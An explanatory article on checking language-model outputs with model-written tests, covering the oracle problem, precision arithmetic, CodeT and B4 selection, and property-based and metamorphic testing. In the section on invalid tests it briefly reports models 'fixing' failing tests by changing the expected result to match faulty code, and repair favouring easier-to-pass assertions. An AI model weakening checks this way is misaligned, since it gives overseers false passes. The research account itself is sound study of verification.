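# Neuro-symbolic verification of language model outputs with generated executable tests

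## What does it mean to check an answer with tests a model wrote?

Neuro-symbolic verification with generated tests checks the output of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants. A language model writes a small program that tests whether an answer meets stated criteria, and a computer runs it on the answer. "Neuro" refers to the model, which is a neural network, and "symbolic" refers to the program, whose instructions the computer follows exactly. Developers use these programs to pick the best of several answers, to help AI agents (models that act through software tools) check their own work, and to filter the examples a model learns from.

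### A sorting function and its test

Suppose a user asks for a function that takes a list of numbers and returns them in ascending order, without changing the original list. A model replies with this Python program:

```python
def ascending(numbers):
    numbers.sort()
    return numbers
```

This program is the *candidate*, the thing under examination. A candidate can equally be a number, a paragraph of text or a record of the actions an agent took. Asked next for a test, the model writes one line:

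```python
assert ascending([3, 1, 2]) == [1, 2, 3]
```

The line holds an input, the list [3, 1, 2], and an *expected result*, the list [1, 2, 3]. The word `assert` makes the line an *assertion*, a statement that must be true or the program stops with an error. The Python interpreter, which runs the code, calls the candidate on the input and gets back [1, 2, 3]. This matches the expected result, so the verdict is PASS.

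The verdict is also wrong. The command `numbers.sort()` rearranges the original list, which the user had ruled out, and the test never looks at the original list after the call. A different test would expose the fault:

```python
original = [3, 1, 2]
ascending(original)
assert original == [3, 1, 2]
```

By the time the interpreter reaches the last line, `original` holds [1, 2, 3], so the assertion fails. *LLM-Based Test Generation*, a survey by Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), uses a sorting function to make this point and also describes the opposite mistake. Suppose the function sorts people by age and two of them are 40. If the request doesn't say which of them comes first, a test that demands one order will reject some correct programs.

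### The neural part and the symbolic part

Every judgement about what the user wanted came from the model. It inferred from the request that order mattered, though in the first test it missed that the original list mattered too. It chose [3, 1, 2] as the list to try and worked out what the answer should be. The interpreter ran the code and compared the result with that answer. Execution therefore guarantees only that the computer applied the check as written, not that the model chose the right check.

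That guarantee is narrow but useful. The interpreter does not skip steps partway through a long calculation, and it gives the same result each time it starts from the same state. A person can also read the assertion and see what it fails to check, which is harder to do with an opinion.

The same division of labour works for text. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes NSVIF, a system that checks whether a text follows the instructions given for it. A model splits the instructions into requirements and writes Python code for those that code can check, such as whether a paragraph contains a given keyword. The interpreter runs the code, and a logic solver combines the results into one verdict. A model checks requirements about tone or topic. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the model may still hallucinate, or produce plausible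 falsehoods, in its share of the work.

Fixed rules could do some of the reading instead, as they did in older tools. UW PLSE's *Tratto*, a post from a programming-languages group at the University of Washington, discusses one such tool, Jdoctor, which matches patterns to turn phrases in a program's documentation into assertions. The documentation for one method promised an error "if the array is empty or has more than one element", but Jdoctor produced a check only for the empty array. The group's own tool, Tratto, has a language model write the assertion while a grammar rules out invalid code. On a set of real Java methods, Tratto wrote 214 correct assertions and 31 wrong ones, while Jdoctor wrote 54 correct and 2 wrong.

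### Unit tests, generated checkers and neural judges

A *unit test* is a short program that tests one small piece of software, usually a single function. In the words of the Python documentation, it "checks for a specific response to a particular set of inputs". Both sorting tests are unit tests. Because a model wrote them, they are also *generated checkers*, which are programs that a language model writes to run on a candidate and return PASS or FAIL.

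Generated checkers extend well beyond unit tests. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to write checkers for agent tasks, where the candidate may be a set of calls to software tools, the final state of a simulated environment, or a change to a large codebase. They point out that a solver needs only one valid solution, while a checker has to accept every valid solution, including those its author never thought of, and reject the invalid ones.

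The main alternative is a *neural judge*, a language model that gives a verdict on a candidate without running anything. Researchers often call this "LLM-as-a-judge", and it is *self-checking* when the model judges its own answer. In the experiments in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan et al., 2025), for instance, a model is given a problem and a proposed solution, reasons in writing, and ends with "correct" or "incorrect". *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) describes a trade-off. Neural judges are flexible, but they can be inconsistent and too easily swayed by an answer that merely looks plausible. Checks in code are often highly accurate where they apply, but they are narrow, and designing one for each task takes a lot of work. Having a model write the code is meant to reduce that work.

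Neither approach is a formal proof. A proof covers every input the specification allows, while a test shows only how a program behaves on the inputs tested. Testing can reveal bugs, but *The Humble Programmer* (Dijkstra, 1972) calls it "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence".

### The oracle problem

Writing down an expected result requires some way of knowing the right answer. Software researchers call the source of that knowledge the *test oracle*, and the difficulty of finding one the *oracle problem*. Barr, Harman and colleagues observe in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that decades of work have produced good methods for generating test inputs automatically, but that none of these methods establishes what a program should do with those inputs. A detailed formal specification would supply the answer, but most testers do not have one, so a person has to decide whether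 an output is right.

Working out the expected output is easy for a list of three numbers. It is harder for a function that counts the ways to cover a chessboard with dominoes. A test for the ordinary eight-by-eight board needs the number 12,988,816, and a model that cannot write the function correctly will probably not produce that number either. Running the candidate and copying its output into the test doesn't help, because the candidate would then pass even if its output were wrong.

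Sometimes a test can check a property of the answer instead of the answer itself. A checker for the sorting function can confirm, without an expected list, that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it and that the output contains the same numbers as the input. This reduces the oracle problem but doesn't eliminate it, because the checker's author still has to know which properties the request implies. An author who forgets that the original list must stay unchanged will let the faulty program through again.

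For most of the history of software testing, people supplied the expected results. William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978 and wrote in 1981 that an oracle might be a table, a hand calculation or an informal description of requirements (the passage is reproduced on DevelopSense, a software-testing site). Kent Beck's testing framework for Smalltalk, its Java version JUnit and later Python's *unittest* ran tests automatically, but programmers still wrote them. Researchers then began to train neural networks to write tests. Liang and colleagues name AthenaTest, which learned from existing pairs of code and tests, and TOGA, which generates assertions. Meanwhile, human-written tests became the standard for judging programs written by models. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced HumanEval, which has 164 hand-written programming problems with an average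 of 7.7 unit tests each. In *CodeT*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had one model write both the programs and the tests, then used the tests to choose among the programs.

### How far to trust a PASS

A candidate is either correct or incorrect, and a checker either passes or fails it, which leaves four possible outcomes.

| | Correct candidate | Incorrect candidate |
|---|---|---|
| **PASS** | correct acceptance | false acceptance |
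| **FAIL** | false rejection | correct rejection |

The first sorting test produced a *false acceptance*. The test that required one order for two people of the same age would produce a *false rejection* whenever a correct program returned them in the other order. These names are clumsier than "false positive" and "false negative", but less ambiguous. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of checker errors in the training of language models, uses "false positive" for an incorrect answer that a checker accepts. In automated bug-hunting, the phrase can mean nearly the reverse, an alarm about software that has no real defect.

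Barr and colleagues call an oracle *sound* if it accepts only correct behaviour, which rules out false acceptances, and *complete* if it accepts all correct behaviour, which rules out false rejections. They say that, in general, no test oracle can be both.

Some errors are inevitable, so we need to know how often a checker makes them. Its *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of correct candidates that receive PASS, and its *true negative rate* (TNR) is the share of incorrect candidates that receive FAIL. A checker that passes everything has a TPR of 100% and a TNR of 0%, so either rate means little without the other. Measuring them requires an independent way to tell which candidates are correct, usually a *reference test suite* of trusted tests that people have written or vetted. Some checkers crash or run out of time before reaching a verdict. Yin and colleagues keep these cases in the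 totals but give no credit for them, which lowers both rates.

A user who sees a PASS wants to know how likely the candidate is to be correct. That depends on the checker's TPR and TNR, and also on how many of the candidates were correct in the first place. Suppose a checker has a TPR of 70% and a TNR of 95%, close to the 67.4% and 94.6% that Yin and colleagues measured for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If 500 of 1,000 candidates are correct, it passes 350 of the correct ones and 25 of the incorrect ones, so about 93% of the candidates it passes are correct. If the task is harder and only 100 of the 1,000 are correct, it passes 70 of those and 45 of the 900 incorrect ones, and the figure drops to about 61%. The checker's TPR and TNR are the same in both cases, but in the second a larger share of the candidates are incorrect.

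The general formula follows from the same count. Let *p* be the share of candidates that are correct. Then *p* × TPR is the share of all candidates that are correct and receive PASS, and (1 − *p*) × (1 − TNR) is the share that are incorrect and receive PASS anyway. Dividing the correct passes by all the passes gives:

**chance that a passed candidate is correct = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)(1 − TNR))**

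Researchers call this quantity *precision*. If correct and incorrect candidates pass equally often (TPR = 1 − TNR), the formula reduces to *p*, and the user learns nothing from a PASS about whether the answer is correct.

When few candidates are correct, false acceptances reduce the chance that a passing candidate is correct far more than false rejections do. If a tenth of candidates are correct, raising the TPR from 70% to 100% increases that chance only from 61% to 69%, while raising the TNR from 95% to 99% increases it to 89%. A low TPR mainly affects the failures, because more of them are correct candidates. When half of 1,000 candidates are correct, the example checker fails 625, of which 150, or 24%, are correct.

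Lu and colleagues apply this arithmetic to rejection sampling, in which a model keeps producing answers until a checker passes one. Their checkers are neural judges, but the calculation is the same for any checker. They define *verifier gain* as the precision minus the model's unaided accuracy. If a model is right on half its tries, the example checker raises its accuracy from 50% to about 93%, a gain of 43 points. If the model is right on a tenth of its tries, the checker raises its accuracy from 10% to about 61%, a gain of 51 points. The checker therefore adds more accuracy for the weaker model, even though a PASS is less reliable there. The weaker model also needs about nine tries on average to get a PASS, while the stronger one needs fewer than three.

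These figures are only as accurate as the values used for *p*, TPR and TNR. A user rarely knows *p* for a new task and has to guess it from the model's record on similar ones. TPR and TNR are averages over the candidates the researchers tested, so they can change with a different set of candidates. Gupta and Joshi conclude that a checker's errors change as the model under training improves. A checker that catches 95% of a weak model's crude mistakes may catch a much smaller share of a strong model's subtle ones.

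## How does a model decide what a correct program should output?

A test needs an input to try and an expected result to compare with the output. Take a task slightly harder than sorting. A user wants a function, `best_run`, that takes a non-empty list of whole numbers and returns the largest sum of any run of one or more neighbouring numbers. For [2, -5, 4, -1, 3] the answer is 6, which comes from the run 4, -1, 3. A model writes this candidate:

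```python
def best_run(numbers):
    best = current = 0
    for x in numbers:
        current = max(0, current + x)
        best = max(best, current)
    return best
```

The program keeps a running total and resets it to zero whenever it turns negative. It correctly returns 6 for the list above. For [-3, -1, -2] it returns 0, although no run in that list adds up to 0. The user asked for a run of at least one number, so the right answer is -1.

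### Two jobs in one test

A computer can generate thousands of random lists in a second, and some will contain only negative numbers. Tools such as EvoSuite and Randoop, which UW PLSE mentions, generate test inputs like this for Java programs. Determining the correct output for each input is harder, and this difficulty is called the oracle problem. Copying the candidate program's own output into the test would record its wrong answer, 0, as the expected result for [-3, -1, -2].

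Choosing inputs can also be hard. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that must say whether a whole number is the sum of two positive even numbers. A program that answers "yes" for every even number is wrong only for 2, so the tests have to include 2. The correct answer is obvious once somebody thinks of trying that number. By contrast, a list of 100,000 numbers for `best_run` is easy to produce, but nobody can work out the answer by hand.

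A finished test doesn't show where its expected result came from. An assertion that `best_run([-3, -1, -2])` equals -1 looks the same whether the model inferred the value from the words "one or more" in the task description or guessed. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviewed 83 studies and sorted them by what a tester could cite to defend a verdict. In 35 studies this was mainly a written description of the intended behaviour, in 17 it was the existing code or its tests, and in another 17 it was only the model's own knowledge. The rest relied on people's judgement (7), other implementations (5) or an earlier version of the program (2). Mughal and Bilal argue that the source limits how far anyone should trust the verdict, but they did not measure whether some sources produce more errors than others.

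### Working it out from the description

The simplest method is to ask the model for the answer. It reads the description, picks an input list, adds up the runs and writes `assert best_run([2, -5, 4, -1, 3]) == 6`. This can take a single request and needs no other program, but the model has to read the description and do the arithmetic correctly.

*Consistency Meets Verification* (Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 model-written Python tests that failed on a benchmark's own solution. The largest group, 28 tests, checked for behaviour that the description didn't specify. Another 19 used a wrong function or called one incorrectly, and 15 got the main logic wrong. Twelve got an edge case wrong, as a test would if it expected `best_run` to return 0 for an all-negative list. Seven broke a stated condition on the inputs, as a test of `best_run` on an empty list would.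 In 12 cases the description was ambiguous or incomplete, so the failure is hard to blame on the model.

The same researchers tried separating the choice of a test's input from the prediction of its result. They reasoned that a model doing both at once may choose easy inputs whose answers it can work out. Their system first asks the model for a test with the expected result left blank, then asks it several times to fill in the blank and keeps the most common answer. Across three models and two sets of Python problems, splitting the jobs raised the share of tests that passed on the benchmark's solution by 4 to 10 percentage points, and voting added another 3 to 13. Voting helps when the model makes occasional mistakes, but not when it consistently reads "one or more" as "any number, including none", because 0 will then be the most common answer.

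### Limiting what the model can write

Tratto, the Java tool from the previous section, also starts from documentation and code, but it restricts what its model can write. The model first decides whether to write an assertion at all. If it decides to, it builds the assertion one symbol at a time. At each step, Tratto collects the symbols that might come next, including the names of the method's parameters, and removes those that would make the expression illegal. The model chooses from the rest, and the assertion ends when it chooses a semicolon. For example, after `result >`, a number may come next but `true` may not, because Java cannot use `>` to compare a number with a truth value.

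In a 2025 paper, UW PLSE and Swiss colleagues compared Tratto with GPT-4o on 274 Java methods, a different set from the one behind the earlier figures. Tratto wrote 186 correct assertions and 72 that were wrong, incomplete or unnecessary. GPT-4o wrote 217 correct assertions and 701 with one of those faults. Tratto's precision was 72% and GPT-4o's was 24%, but Tratto found only 52% of the assertions it should have found, while GPT-4o found 89%. Some of GPT-4o's assertions were useless because they could never fail, such as one stating that a value either is or isn't null. The researchers left GPT-4o out of a further experiment because 552 of its assertions did not compile.

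The grammar explains only part of Tratto's precision. A version with the training but without the symbol-by-symbol restriction was 6 percentage points less accurate. Training probably accounts for much of the rest, since it taught the model when to write nothing. An assertion that compiles can also be false, as `result >= 0` is for `best_run`.

### Computing the answer with a slow program

A model may find it easier to write a program that computes the answer than to work out the answer itself. The program can be slow as long as it is simple:

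```python
def slow_best_run(numbers):
    n = len(numbers)
    return max(sum(numbers[i:j])
               for i in range(n)
               for j in range(i + 1, n + 1))
```

This program adds up every run and returns the largest sum. It has no running total to reset, so there is less to get wrong. *Solvita* (2026) describes a system for programming-contest problems. Its instructions tell the model to prefer this kind of program, an independent solver that is exact on small inputs, over a "brittle formula". Running both versions of `best_run` on random short lists soon exposes the fault. For [-1], the slow program returns -1 and the candidate returns 0.

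The main drawback is computing time. A list of *n* numbers contains *n*(*n* + 1)/2 runs, which is 15 for five numbers and about 5 billion for 100,000. The slow program can therefore supply expected results only for fairly short lists, so a candidate that fails only on long ones will pass.

The slow program can also be wrong. If the model starts its maximum at zero here too, both programs return 0 for [-1] and the test passes. Reference programs written by people have faults too. He et al. collected up to eight for each contest problem and kept the expected outputs only if two programs agreed on more than 90% of the inputs. Of about 32,500 problems, they lost 6.6% because every reference program they had was wrong, and another 5.9% because this agreement check left no outputs.

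Some tasks have several right answers, so a single expected result is misleading. If the user had wanted the run itself instead of its sum, both [3] and [3, -3, 3] would be correct for [3, -3, 3], and a test that compares the output with one of them would reject the other. About a quarter of the problems in He and colleagues' collection needed a special function, written by a model, to judge the output. One problem requires two different numbers within a range, the first of which divides the second. Its judging function checks those conditions without using the reference answer.

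### Checking a property

*Property-based testing* applies the same idea to many inputs. The tester states a property that every right answer must have, and a generator produces the inputs. A library such as Hypothesis, for Python, runs the test on 100 inputs by default. If one fails, the library looks for a smaller input that also fails. Here is a property-based test for `best_run`:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

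@given(st.lists(st.integers(), min_size=1))
def test_best_run(numbers):
    assert best_run(numbers) >= max(numbers)
```

The answer can never be smaller than the largest number in the list, because that number is a run on its own. The faulty candidate passes this check, since 0 is larger than any negative number. It fails a second property, which requires the answer to equal the largest number when every number is negative. Hypothesis would probably reduce the failure to the list [-1].

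Finding strong enough properties can be hard. *Spec-Driven PBT* (2026) cites research in which practitioners named this as the main obstacle to using property-based testing. It also cites a study in which models wrote better tests when they stated a property before turning it into code.

Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, tried the method on ten established programs, including the PostgreSQL database, the Clang compiler and the machine-learning library PyTorch. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 5 one documented feature at a time. The agent read the documentation and code, wrote tests, ran them and revised any test whose failure it judged to be a false alarm. It wrote 2,352 tests for 300 features, at about $2.20 per feature. In a sample of these tests, 54% mainly checked one output against a condition,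 21% compared two runs and 19% compared two implementations. The program's documentation stated the property in 78% of cases.

The tests produced 627 distinct failures. Two of the researchers examined 30 and judged 9 (30%) to be real faults. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%. A low share isn't surprising, because most features of a mature program work, so mistaken tests can cause most of the failures even when most tests are right.

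In a longer search, an AI agent discarded apparent false alarms, and the researchers read the remaining cases before filing 180 bug reports. Maintainers have confirmed 109 and rejected 3. Of the confirmed bugs, 65 were new, and other people had independently reported the other 44. Crashes, uncaught errors and hangs accounted for 24 of the 180 reports. The other 156 concerned wrong results, which a tester can notice only with some idea of the correct output. For example, a text-replacement function in the ArangoDB database returned null instead of an empty string when given an empty string.

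### Comparing two runs or two programs

*Metamorphic testing*, which T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed in 1998, compares runs of the same program on related inputs, so nobody needs to know the right answer for any of them. For instance, reversing a list should not change the result of `best_run`. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) emphasises that a tester only has to define the relation once to apply it to millions of generated inputs.

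The faulty candidate passes the reversal test because it returns 0 for an all-negative list in either direction. A more useful test adds 1 to every number. This must raise the correct answer by at least 1, because the best run contains at least one number. The candidate fails because it returns 0 for both [-3] and [-2].

The usual mistake is to choose a relation that is plausible but false. For example, shuffling a list can change the output of `best_run`, which is 4 for [4, -9, 3] and 7 for [4, 3, -9]. A model might assume otherwise because shuffling doesn't change a list's total or its largest number, and a test based on that assumption would reject correct programs. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) calls the source of the relations the method's "perennial weakness", because people guess them, crowd-source them or mine them from existing material.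 Mathematical optimisation, the paper's own subject, is a rare exception because theory supplies provably valid relations.

*Differential testing* runs two programs on the same input and treats a disagreement as a possible fault, without assuming that either program is correct. If two versions of `best_run` return 0 and -1 for the same list, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. The two programs can be parts of one system. One test in Naziri and colleagues' study used PostgreSQL to get a particular value from a group of rows in two ways, directly and by listing all the values and picking out the one at the same position, and the results disagreed.

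A second implementation rarely exists for new code. A model can write one, but the second program may repeat the first one's mistake. Mughal and Bilal therefore rank comparison with an independently written reference above agreement among existing programs, and agreement among programs from the same model below both.

### Reproducing a reported bug

Sometimes a user has already supplied the expected result. Suppose someone reports that `best_run([-3, -1, -2])` returns 0 and should return -1. The model can turn this into a test almost word for word:

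```python
assert best_run([-3, -1, -2]) == -1
```

A test generated from a bug report should fail on the current program and pass once somebody fixes the fault. Liang and colleagues discuss LIBRO, which generates such tests, and SWT-Bench, which evaluates them using real fixes.

Having both versions makes the test easy to check, but the fixed version usually doesn't exist yet when a developer wants the test. Until then the developer sees only a failure, and a test can fail for the wrong reason, such as a misspelt function name. Many bug reports don't give the correct output. If the user had written only that `best_run` "gives nonsense for negative numbers", the model would still have to work out the -1 from the description. The method also works only for faults that somebody has already noticed.

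### How often are generated tests invalid?

Researchers usually count a test as valid if it passes on some existing program, so the figures depend on which program they use.

Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2026), in *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?*, asked three models to write tests for six open-source Java projects containing 393 classes. Their plain prompt included the code, and they sent any errors back to the model for up to five rounds of repair. Depending on whether the prompt covered a whole class or a single method, 51% to 53% of the tests compiled and passed with GPT-4o mini, 56% to 57% with Llama 3.3, and 62% to 66% with DeepSeek V3. About a fifth of all the tests did not compile.

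This study counts a test as valid if it agrees with the existing code. If one of the projects had contained the faulty `best_run`, a test expecting 0 for [-3, -1, -2] would have counted as valid and a test expecting -1 as invalid. So some failing tests may have been right, and some passing tests may have been wrong. Konstantinou and colleagues still suspect that wrong expected results were the main reason why tests that compiled went on to fail. In other cases, the model had badly set up the stand-ins for outside software that a test needed. Repair can worsen the problem of tests agreeing with faulty code, because a model that learns that the program returned 0 can "fix" the test by changing the -1. Liang and colleagues describe a study that found a similar problem, in which repeated repair favoured assertions that were easier to pass. *PBT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for property-based testing,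 instructs agents to derive their tests from the documentation without reading the code.

Taherkhani and colleagues used a better standard. Their models wrote tests from descriptions of Python problems, and a test was valid if it ran without error on the benchmark's reference solution, which the models had not seen. When a model wrote each test in one step, 35–70% were valid. Google's Gemma 3.3 had the lowest rates on both sets of problems, and GPT-5 mini had the highest single rate. Splitting test writing into separate steps and voting raised the range to 51–77%, and discarding tests that disagreed with a consensus of model-written programs raised it to 84–91%. This standard is still imperfect because a vague description can allow answers that the reference solution doesn't give.

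In *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models*, Alves, Rocha and colleagues (2025) ran tests written by GPT-4o, Amazon Q and Llama 3.3 on the HumanEval solutions. They counted a test suite as valid if it ran successfully on the solution. They recorded 151 errors, of which 65% were failed assertions and 11% were indentation mistakes, all from Amazon Q. The percentages they give for each model are shares of these 151 errors, not failure rates. For example, the 6.6% for GPT-4o when it worked from descriptions means 10 errors. The study is therefore more useful for learning what goes wrong than how often. The high share of failed assertions fits the view that the expected result is the hardest part of a test to get right.

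None of these three studies tested the strongest models of 2026, which probably write fewer invalid tests. Naziri and colleagues did use a recent model, but their 30% is the share of failures that revealed real faults, not the share of all tests that were valid.

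## How can faulty tests still pick out a correct program?

If only 70% of a model's tests are valid, a correct program has about a 3% chance of passing ten out of ten, so a developer who rejected every program that failed a test would throw away nearly all the correct ones. *Selection by agreement* avoids this. A model writes many programs and many tests for the same task, a computer runs every program on every test, and the developer looks for a large group of programs that pass the same large set of tests.

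### An example with ten programs

Take `best_run` again, the function that returns the largest sum of any run of one or more neighbouring numbers. A model writes ten programs and six tests:

```python
assert best_run([2, -5, 4, -1, 3]) == 6
assert best_run([1, 2, 3]) == 6
assert best_run([5]) == 5
assert best_run([-3, -1, -2]) == -1
assert best_run([-4]) == -4
assert best_run([4, -9, 3]) == 7
```

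The last test is wrong because its expected result adds 4 and 3 but skips the -9 between them. The right answer is 4. The computer groups programs that pass exactly the same tests, then multiplies the number of programs in each group by the number of tests they pass.

| What the programs return | Programs | Tests passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| 0 if every number is negative, otherwise the correct answer | 3 | 3 | 9 |
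| The sum of the whole list | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| The largest single number | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| The sum of all the positive numbers | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The correct group wins even though all four of its programs fail the last test and an incorrect program passes it. Researchers call such a test *toxic*. It doesn't change the outcome here because only one program makes the same mistake as the test. Nobody had to work out which test was wrong to choose the correct group.

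This scoring method comes from CodeT, in which Chen and colleagues assume that the model samples its programs and tests independently. They also assume that incorrect programs tend to be wrong in different ways, so two of them will rarely pass the same tests by chance. The idea resembles RANSAC, a 1981 method for finding a consensus in noisy data.

CodeT sampled 100 programs and up to 500 tests for each HumanEval problem. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 47.0% of the problems with a single program and 65.8% when CodeT chose among the 100. Much stronger models have since replaced code-davinci-002, but the experiments also show why CodeT scores each group by both the number of programs in it and the number of tests they pass. With the same model, ranking groups only by the number of programs gave 55.9%, and ranking them only by the number of tests passed gave 58.4%. For a weaker model, code-cushman-001,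 counting only tests gave 29.9%, which was worse than the 33.5% it achieved without selection.

One HumanEval problem is to check whether all the numbers in a list are below a threshold. A group of 30 incorrect programs, which also accepted numbers equal to the threshold, passed 226 tests. The correct group passed only 218 but ranked first because it contained 61 programs, whereas a ranking based only on tests passed would have selected an incorrect program.

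### When programs and tests share a mistake

Now suppose the model often misreads "one or more" as "any number, including none". It writes ten new programs, of which four are correct and six return 0 for any list of negative numbers. It also writes nine new tests, all on such lists. Five expect the right answer and four expect 0.

The correct group scores 4 × 5 = 20. The other group scores 6 × 4 = 24 and wins, although most of the tests are right. Its programs pass the faulty tests because both contain the same misreading.

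In their experiments, Chen and colleagues used the square root of the number of programs, because they thought that passing more tests should count for more than having more programs that agree. This worked as well as the plain product or better. Here it also puts the correct group ahead, by 10 to 9.8. But adding a single test that both groups pass, such as `best_run([1, 2, 3]) == 6`, changes the scores to 12 and 12.25, and the wrong group wins again, because each test that both groups pass adds more to the score of the larger one.

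The same thing happened on a real HumanEval problem. The task was to sort a list in ascending or descending order, depending on whether the "sum( first index value, last index value)" was odd or even. The correct reading adds the first and last numbers, but some programs added up the whole list. Four of these incorrect programs passed 138 tests, while three correct programs passed 158. The incorrect group scores higher when the number of programs is multiplied by the number of tests, 552 to 474, and still does when the square root of the number of programs is used instead, 276 to about 274.

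On 53 of the 164 problems, code-cushman-001 produced a correct program that did not make the top group. The researchers blamed about a fifth of these failures on ambiguous descriptions, missed corner cases, missing import statements and similar issues. They attributed the rest to the model misunderstanding the description.

Sampling more programs can make the problem worse. In *B4*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024) analysed how CodeT's score behaves as the number of programs grows and the tests stay the same. The outcome depends on the chance that a new program will join a group, multiplied by the number of tests that group passes. As more programs are sampled, the chance that an incorrect group outscores the correct one approaches zero if the correct group's product is larger, and 100% if it is smaller.

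In the second example, with the plain product, these figures are 0.4 × 5 = 2 for the correct group and 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 for the other. If each new program has a 40% chance of being correct and otherwise contains the misreading, the correct group wins about 37% of the time with ten programs, 18% with 100 and 0.2% with 1,000. If the chance is 60%, it wins about 83% of the time with ten programs and 99.9% with 100. Voting removes scattered errors, but an error that most programs share becomes more likely to win as programs are added.

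### What do more tests add?

A simpler method ignores the groups and picks the program that passes the most tests. Chen, Hong and colleagues proved that its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of correct tests grows, if incorrect programs sometimes fail them. Accuracy falls as the number of incorrect programs grows, because one of them will eventually pass as many tests as the correct programs by luck. Both results assume that incorrect programs pass or fail each test independently.

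*Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of adding tests. For each problem in HumanEval Plus, a version of HumanEval with stricter tests, one model wrote 200 programs. A second model wrote 100 tests after seeing the problem and a candidate program. Each test contained several inputs with expected results, and a program passed only if it got all of them right.

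When GPT-4o wrote the tests, using more tests raised the share of problems solved by 11 percentage points with programs from the small model Llama 3 8B, and by 5 points with programs from the larger Llama 3 70B. But in one pairing of models, the share of problems solved fell as the number of programs rose, which fits the theory.

The researchers also divided the problems into five levels of difficulty, leaving out those for which no program was correct. Extra tests helped most on the hard problems. On an easy problem, most of the programs are correct, so even a poor choice will usually succeed. This suggests using more tests on harder problems, but when the researchers tried this with a model that predicted difficulty, they gained at most about half a point for the same amount of computing.

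They then trained a small model, CodeRM-8B, to write tests. The table compares a randomly chosen program with the one that passed the most CodeRM-8B tests.

| Model that wrote the programs | HumanEval Plus, random choice | HumanEval Plus, chosen by tests | LiveCodeBench, random choice | LiveCodeBench, chosen by tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.6% | 72.0% | 12.0% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.7% | 78.7% | 25.3% | 27.7% |
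| GPT-4o mini | 83.0% | 86.4% | 34.8% | 39.2% |

For the two Llama models, the gains were smaller on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent and more difficult problems. This is consistent with the finding that tests help most on hard problems, because that comparison left out problems with no correct program among the candidates, where selection can't help. Cai (2026), in *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection*, examined 1,345 sets of 16 programs, mostly for contest problems. In 774 sets, no program passed all the held-out tests used to judge correctness.

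Combining tests also changes the balance between false rejections and false acceptances. A single test generated by CodeRM-8B wrongly rejected 38.6% of correct programs and wrongly accepted 11.2% of incorrect ones. With a vote across 100 tests, false rejections fell to 22.7%, but false acceptances rose to 16.5%. Overall accuracy rose from 70% to 80%.

Adding tests improves accuracy by less and less, while the compute required keeps growing. CodeT with code-davinci-002 scored 56.5% on HumanEval with ten tests per problem, 64.2% with up to 100, and 65.8% with up to 500. Running 100 programs on 500 tests takes 50,000 runs for one problem. Generating the tests also takes compute. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) used up to 500 tests per problem when it ran CodeT on HumanEval Plus, but only up to 100 on LiveCodeBench, because tests for longer problems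 took more compute to generate.

### Can a better score help?

Chen, Hong and colleagues tried to replace CodeT's rule of thumb with a calculation of probabilities. Their method, B4, takes each group in turn and supposes that its programs are the correct ones. The tests they pass must then be correct, and the rest must be wrong. B4 uses four counts:

- *r*, the number of times the other programs pass a correct test, out of *R* runs
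- *w*, the number of times the other programs pass a wrong test, out of *W* runs
- *p*, the number of correct programs, out of *P*
- *t*, the number of correct tests, out of *T*

The score is a product of four values of the *beta function*, B, which gives the method its name:

**B(*r* + 1, *R* − *r* + 1) × B(*w* + 1, *W* − *w* + β) × B(*p* + α, *P* − *p* + 1) × B(*t* + α, *T* − *t* + 1)**

Each factor measures how well one count fits what the researchers expected before seeing the results. A large α favours groups with many programs and tests, as CodeT does. A large β represents the assumption that an incorrect program will rarely pass an incorrect test, because both would have to contain the same mistake.

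On problems where fewer than half of the programs were correct, B4 solved on average 10–12% more than CodeT in relative terms. On the hardest set, B4 raised the share solved from 16% to 24%, while choosing at random solved 7%.

B4 does not solve the problem of shared misreadings. In the second `best_run` example, the programs in each group pass every test that the other group fails, so the belief behind β is false whichever group is correct. With α and β both set to 10, as in the researchers' worked example, the formula scores the misreading group about 20 times higher than the correct group. Chen, Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a misread problem can make incorrect programs more likely to pass incorrect tests.

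Calculating the probabilities more exactly doesn't help either. B4 simplifies its calculation by treating the programs in a group as either all correct or all incorrect. Cai calculated the exact probability that each program was correct under B4's assumptions and compared the resulting choices with B4's. At the usual settings, the choices were the same in all 2,421 comparisons on one collection of results and all 4,035 on another. Any improvement therefore has to come from better tests or better assumptions.

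CodeT and B4 assume that two programs agree only if they pass exactly the same tests, so a difference on one test out of 500 separates them. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each pair of programs partial credit for the share of tests on which they agree, and proves that this gives a less noisy estimate of how similar they are. When GPT-OSS-120B wrote ten programs and ten sets of tests for each of 143 quantum-computing problems, a random choice was right 42.0% of the time, CodeT 51.3%, and a version of CodeT with partial credit 54.1%. Picking the program with the highest average share of passed tests also gave 54.1%, and this method beat B4 in a separate comparison. On difficult problems from BigCodeBench, partial credit gave 38.2%, compared with 37.2% for a random choice.

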